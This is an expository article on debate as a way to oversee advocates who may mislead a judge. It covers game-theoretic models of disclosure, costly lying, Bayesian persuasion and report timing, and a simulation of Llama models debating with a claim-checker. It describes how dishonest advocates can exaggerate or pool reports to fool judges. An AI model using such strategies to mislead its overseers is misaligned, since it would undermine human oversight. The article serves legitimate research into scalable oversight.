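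The same idea helps in the seven-fact example when each side may show only three facts. The correct side can choose among four sets of three, while the other side has only one. A random ranking would therefore make the judge right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for counting alone.

In this example, a simple rule lets the correct side win every debate. The judge places the seven facts in a circle, numbered 1 to 7. After each side has shown three, one fact remains hidden, and the judge sides with whoever showed the next fact after it. The correct side has four facts, and any four on the circle include at least two neighbors, so it can always hide the first of a neighboring pair and show the second. The other side has only three facts and must show them all, so it cannot prevent this.

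No rule can do this with one advocate. The judge could announce which sets of three facts it will accept, but the judge must accept at least 12 of the 35 possible sets to ensure that an honest consultant always has an acceptable one. One such list divides the facts into groups A (three facts), B (two) and C (two). It contains every set made up of all three facts from A, two from A and one from B, two from B and one from C, or two from C and one from A. A dishonest consultant has only one set to offer, which has a 12 in 35 chance of being on the list, so judge accuracy is 82.9%, the highest possible with one advocate and three disclosures. The second advocate adds 17 percentage points even for a sceptical judge, but only if the judge uses a rule like the one with the circle.

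### When the judge can check only a few claims

These models assume that every fact shown is true. In practice, somebody has to check the claims, and a 2026 simulation suggests that a small number of checks can do harm. The simulation used page-long descriptions of three invented continents, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and 106 questions that each required several facts from the descriptions. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one.

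Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model much weaker than today's best, debated each question three times, making 318 debates in total. The debaters could read the description, but the judge could not. The judge was either the same model or the smaller Llama 3 8B. After reading the debate, the judge could ask another copy of the larger model whether the description supported particular claims, and the possible answers were yes, no and not addressed.

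| Checks allowed | Accuracy, 70B judge | Accuracy, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% | – |

Both judges were less accurate with one, two or five checks than with none. The drop is clear for the larger judge, but the smaller judge's drop with one check may be due to chance. The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, too few to show that 20 checks are better than none.

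The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found two main causes. In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the judge had checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the checker had rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". The judge then trusted the honest debater less.

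The smaller judge more often made a different mistake, which accounted for about 80% of its cases. It checked a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and took the confirmation as support for the wrong answer. Better checking would not prevent this, because the claim was true. A judge who gives such facts too much weight can go wrong even when advocates never lie.

The first problem may come mostly from the unreliable checker, as the researcher acknowledges. The simulation also had no condition with a single advocate, so it does not show whether a few checks would reduce or increase debate's lead over consultancy. The judges themselves chose which claims to check. Kovařík and Carey ignored lies on the grounds that an opponent would point them out, so a natural next experiment would let each debater choose which of the other's claims the judge checks.

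## Advocates who can lie at a cost

In the models discussed so far, an advocate either makes the same case whether or not it has a rival, or shows only true facts. In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, advocates can make false claims at a cost. This cost, which might be legal, reputational or technical, rises with the size of the lie. Each advocate weighs it against the chance of winning, so adding a rival changes how often an advocate lies.

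### One advocate and the smallest lie that works

An advocate sees a number θ, called the state, and reports a number to the judge, who must say yes or no. In the paper's linear-quadratic class, payoffs rise in a straight line with θ, and the cost of a lie grows with the square of its size. One case that Sanesi and Vaccari plot draws θ from a standard bell curve and has these payoffs:

- The judge gains θ by saying yes and nothing by saying no, so it wants to say yes when θ is zero or more.
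- The yes-advocate gains θ + 1 from a yes, so it wants one whenever θ is above −1.
- A report that differs from θ by d costs the advocate d².

Suppose the judge says yes to any report of at least 0.39. If θ is −0.2, the advocate reports 0.39, because the lie costs about 0.35 and a yes is worth 0.8. If θ is −0.39, reporting 0.39 costs 0.61, exactly what a yes is then worth. For any lower θ, the advocate tells the truth and the judge says no.

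The advocate also exaggerates when θ is between 0 and 0.39 (the exact figure is (√17 − 1)/8), since the judge would reject an honest report. The advocate therefore sends the same report, 0.39, in every state from −0.39 to 0.39, which economists call pooling. These states average zero, so a judge who sees that report is only just willing to say yes. The judge is wrong whenever θ is between −0.39 and 0, which happens 15.2% of the time, so its accuracy is 84.8%. By symmetry, accuracy would be the same if a coin flip gave the single advocate the other side.

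### What changes when a rival arrives

The model can also include a no-advocate with the opposite bias, who wants the judge to say no whenever θ is below 1 and faces the same penalty for lying. Both advocates report at the same time. The judge's best rule in this symmetric case is to add the two reports and say yes if the total is zero or more.

Neither advocate can always tell the same lie. If the yes-advocate always reported 0.39, its rival could win by reporting slightly less than −0.39, and the yes-advocate would bear the cost of lying and still lose. So when θ is between −0.39 and 0.39, both choose at random between the truth and exaggerations of various sizes, and outside that range both report the truth.

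An advocate randomizes only between options it finds equally good, and this determines the probabilities. In the example with θ = −0.2, the yes-advocate must report at least 0.2 to beat an honest no-advocate. That lie lowers its payoff by 0.16, and a yes is worth 0.8 to it, so it breaks even if the lie works 20% of the time. The no-advocate must therefore be honest 20% of the time. By similar reasoning, the yes-advocate must be honest 80% of the time.

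In this state, the advocate whose side is right lies far more often than the one whose side is wrong, because it exaggerates to protect itself against a possible lie from its rival. The judge reaches the wrong verdict 13.9% of the time, compared with 100% with the yes-advocate alone.

Over all states, the second advocate cuts the judge's error rate from 15.2% to 5.5%. It also introduces mistaken noes, which make up half of the remaining errors, whereas every error with one advocate was a mistaken yes. The remaining errors tend to occur when θ is close to zero and little is at stake, so the judge's expected loss from errors falls by about 81%, more than the error rate does.

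### Why the choice of equilibrium matters

The judge with one advocate could have demanded a report higher than 0.39. Suppose it says yes only to reports of 1 or more. The advocate is willing to send such a report only if θ is at least zero, so the judge is always right. The table shows some possible demands in the same example.

| Advocates and judge's rule | Mistaken yeses | Mistaken noes | Accuracy |
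|---|---|---|---|
| One, judge demands 0.39 | 15.2% | 0% | 84.8% |
| One, judge demands 0.7 | 7.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| One, judge demands 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two, judge adds the reports | 2.8% | 2.8% | 94.5% |

Each row is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The judge can keep demanding 1 because the advocate never reports 0.9, so the judge never sees evidence against the belief that a report of 0.9 would be a lie. Adding a second advocate raises accuracy by almost 10 points or lowers it by more than 5, depending on which row is used for one advocate. Games with two advocates also have several equilibria, so the choice of equilibria can make either one advocate or two look better.

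Sanesi and Vaccari show that two standard tests for excluding implausible beliefs rule out none of the one-advocate outcomes. They therefore propose a new test and apply it to both games. Its main idea is that a report should not become more persuasive merely because many states share it. If the judge strictly prefers yes at a shared report, it must also say yes to slightly lower reports. The advocate would then switch to one of those less costly lies, and the outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. Only the outcome in the first row survives, because there the judge is exactly indifferent. With two advocates, the test selects the mixed outcome in the last row.

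The comparison is consistent, but it sets debate against the least informative equilibrium with one advocate. Sanesi and Vaccari acknowledge that their test is an assumption that does not follow from correct belief updating. A judge able to announce its demand in advance would have no reason to choose 0.39.

The stricter judge needs to know how much lying costs. If the cost is half what the judge believes, the yes-advocate can report 1 without a net loss whenever θ is above −0.24, and accuracy drops from 100% to 90.7%. With two advocates, the judge can still add the reports without knowing the cost, provided it is the same for both, and accuracy is 93.1%. As in the noise model, the judge in a debate does not have to set a threshold.

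### When the rival's lies are cheap

In the selected equilibria, a second advocate strictly helps the judge whenever the two sides mirror each other, even without normal distributions or quadratic lying costs. In the linear-quadratic class, the second advocate also strictly helps when the biases mirror each other and lying costs the second advocate more than the first.

For other cases, Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the second advocate helps once its lies are costly enough. An advocate whose lies are very costly stays close to the truth, so it adds almost no distortion of its own but still exposes the other side's. The required cost is finite for every one-advocate equilibrium except the fully informative one, but it rises without limit as the judge becomes more sceptical, so no single cost makes debate better than all of these equilibria.

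Their theorem gives no general ranking when the second advocate's cost of lying is low. Making that advocate more biased does not make up for the low cost, because it changes how strong a counter-report the advocate needs but does not always improve the judge's decisions.

If lying costs nothing, the judge can ignore one of the advocates, and debate may then be no better than consultancy. Sanesi and Vaccari cite Krishna and Morgan (2001) and later work on this case, where the benefit of a second biased expert depends on the experts' preferences, the timing of their reports and how many dimensions the question has.

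Better verdicts may also lower the advocates' combined payoff by more than they raise the judge's. In one numerical example with a strongly biased yes-advocate, the three players' total payoff is about 1.550 with one advocate. With two, it approaches 1.547 as the second advocate's cost of lying grows. A regulator might care about this loss, even though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers.

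### Advocates who commit to publishing the result

Another group of models rules out lies by having each advocate design a test before anyone knows the outcome and letting the judge see both the design and the result. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. An advocate can mislead the judge only by choosing a test that is uninformative where information would hurt the advocate's case.

For example, suppose a judge thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and accepts it at 50% or more. An advocate who wants acceptance designs a test that always comes out positive if the claim is true and three times in seven if it is false. A positive result raises the judge's belief to exactly 50%, so the judge accepts 60% of the time. Half of those acceptances are wrong, and the judge's accuracy is 70%, the same as if it had rejected every claim without seeing a test. An advocate who wants rejection would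 provide no test, which also leaves accuracy at 70%.

When both advocates take part, the one who wants rejection can add a test that confirms a true claim 1% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. An inconclusive result lowers the judge's belief from 50% to about 49.7%, which is enough for a rejection, so the judge now accepts only 0.3% of claims. The advocate for acceptance would do better to reveal the truth, which would get 30% of claims accepted.

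The main result of *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) rests on this logic. Either side can reveal everything, so in a zero-sum game each side ends up exactly as well off as it would be under full revelation. If one side's test leaves any doubt, the other can usually exploit that doubt with an extreme test of its own. With two possible answers, every equilibrium reveals the truth unless the advocates don't care what the judge believes. Debate accuracy in the example is therefore 100%, compared with 70% for consultancy.

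Equilibrium selection matters much less here, because the result covers every equilibrium. The result also holds approximately when the advocates' interests are almost exactly opposed. The advocates do not need an unlimited choice of tests. Ravindran and Cui describe two lobbyists who can choose only how many people to examine with the same imperfect test of a chemical's safety. If they may repeat the test as often as they like, with full revelation as the limiting case, the politician almost always learns the truth.

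Adding a second advocate can make the judge less accurate if the advocates have only a few tests to choose from. In a deliberately artificial counterexample, the judge starts at 50% confidence, and each advocate can stay silent, run one informative test or run one that is almost worthless. Each advocate is rewarded only if the judge ends at particular levels of confidence. Alone, each would choose its informative test, and the judge would be 75% accurate with one advocate and 74% with the other. Together, both choose the nearly worthless test to stop the other from hitting its target, and accuracy falls to 51.3%. Letting them reveal everything would add a second equilibrium with perfect accuracy, but the 51.3% equilibrium would remain.

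Ravindran and Cui construct cases where interests are only partly opposed and adding an advocate, or increasing the conflict between two advocates, makes the equilibrium less informative. Their guarantee therefore suits debate, which is zero-sum, better than a panel of experts with mixed interests.

### Experts who compete to be heard

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies a judge who sees how each of two experts has committed to report and then chooses one to hear.

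In their example, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of two experts has a small chance of being unbiased, in which case it wants what the judge wants. Otherwise it wants the policy adopted even if it is harmful. The judge does not know which kind each expert is. The table shows the judge's accuracy when each expert has a 10% chance of being unbiased and when both are certainly biased.

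| What the judge hears | 10% chance of being unbiased | Certainly biased |
|---|---|---|
| The only expert available | 55% | 50% |
| Both experts, in one equilibrium | 59.5% | 50% |
| One of two experts, chosen by the judge | 100% | As low as 50% |

When the judge hears both experts, a biased expert can recommend adoption every time. Its recommendation fails only if the policy is harmful and the other expert is unbiased, and in that case the biased expert could not have changed the verdict anyway. If the judge will hear only one expert, each must compete to be chosen. An expert whom the judge would pass over can copy its rival's way of reporting, correct some of the errors when doing so also serves its own interests, and become the better choice for the judge. The competition continues until no errors remain.

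The judge can therefore prefer hearing one expert to hearing both, but only because a second expert is waiting to replace the first, so this is not an argument for having only one potential consultant. The advantage of hearing one expert also depends on the equilibrium. If both experts reveal everything, neither can gain by changing its report, so a judge who hears both could also be right every time.

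The result of Gradwohl and colleagues requires some doubt about what each expert wants, including a chance that the expert agrees with the judge. Even a tiny chance is enough, but the guarantee no longer holds if both experts are known to be biased. Debaters with publicly assigned sides don't meet this condition, because everyone knows that one of them always wants the wrong answer to win. The experts must also be able to commit in advance. In a second example, a regulator choosing between two experts is always right if they commit, but may have to guess if they can't.

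### Opponents who choose when to report

Advocates can also mislead by delaying bad news, without lying or designing tests. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two advocates who report on a condition that keeps switching between 0 and 1. Every report is true, but each advocate decides how often to report in each state, within a fixed budget. One advocate wants the judge to believe the condition is 1, and the other wants the judge to believe it is 0.

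The judge knows both reporting policies and can either ignore all reports and always say 0, or repeat the latest report until a new one arrives. In the paper's numerical example, the condition is 0 for 60% of the time, so always saying 0 is 60% accurate.

Suppose the 1-advocate has a budget of 2 and no opponent. It would like to report only when the condition is 1, but the judge would then stop listening. It must spend at least half its budget on reports of 0 to prevent this. It spends exactly half, so the judge is again 60% accurate and gains nothing by listening.

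The opposing 0-advocate can add reports of 0, but adding only a few would backfire, because the 1-advocate could cut its own reports of 0 by the same amount and use the savings for more reports of 1. The 0-advocate therefore either stays silent or spends its whole budget. In this example, it spends only if its budget is at least 2.

| Budget of the 0-advocate | Its choice | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
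| Below 2 | Silence | 60% |
| Exactly 2 | Either | 60% or 65.7% |
| 4 | Full intervention | 70% |
| Very large | Full intervention | Approaches 76% |

At a budget of exactly 2, silence and intervention are equally good for both advocates, but the judge is 5.7 points more accurate with intervention. If the 1-advocate's budget is below about 1.16, its opponent stays silent, however large the opponent's own budget is. The noise models assume that a second advocate always argues its case, but here it may stay silent because the status quo suits it well enough, and the judge then gets no benefit from having an opponent available.

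When the opponent does intervene, the judge's accuracy can rise without an increase in the total budget. Gundogan and Bastopcu show that a single advocate with a budget of 8 still leaves the judge at 60% accuracy. Splitting that budget into 3.5 for the 1-advocate and 4.5 for the 0-advocate raises accuracy to 73.5%, the best this judge could achieve with that amount of reporting.

### A judge who understands the advocates

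In all four models, the judge reasons correctly about the advocates' incentives. It knows how biased they may be and what reports, tests or timing they can use, and it responds as well as it can. Gundogan and Bastopcu relax this assumption slightly, since their judge learns nothing from silence, but it still knows whether listening is worthwhile. In the noise models, by contrast, a judge may be impressed by a vivid quotation without asking why the advocate chose it.

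Some kinds of noise would do little damage. Suppose the judge in Ravindran and Cui's model always forms the right belief but sometimes acts on it carelessly, accepting a claim it considers 45% likely. The advocates' payoffs would still depend nonlinearly on that belief, so the model's argument for full revelation would still hold. The argument would not cover a judge who misreads the tests, because the advocates could then benefit from the misreading.

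The example from Sanesi and Vaccari shows how much the assumption can matter. A judge who takes a single advocate's report at face value says yes to any report of zero or more. The yes-advocate then gains more than it loses by lying whenever θ is above −0.62, and accuracy is 76.8%. With two advocates, a naive judge might average their reports. This gives the same verdicts as adding them, which is the best rule in the symmetric case, so accuracy is 94.5%. The second advocate therefore raises the naive judge's accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for the judge in the selected equilibrium, and lowers the most sceptical judge's accuracy by more than 5.

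A naive judge loses some of that benefit when the advocates' lying costs differ. If the no-advocate's lies cost a quarter as much as its rival's, it exaggerates more, and a judge who keeps averaging the reports is right about 88% of the time. Most of the judge's errors are now mistaken noes. To correct for this, the judge would have to know which advocate has the lower lying cost and give its reports less weight.
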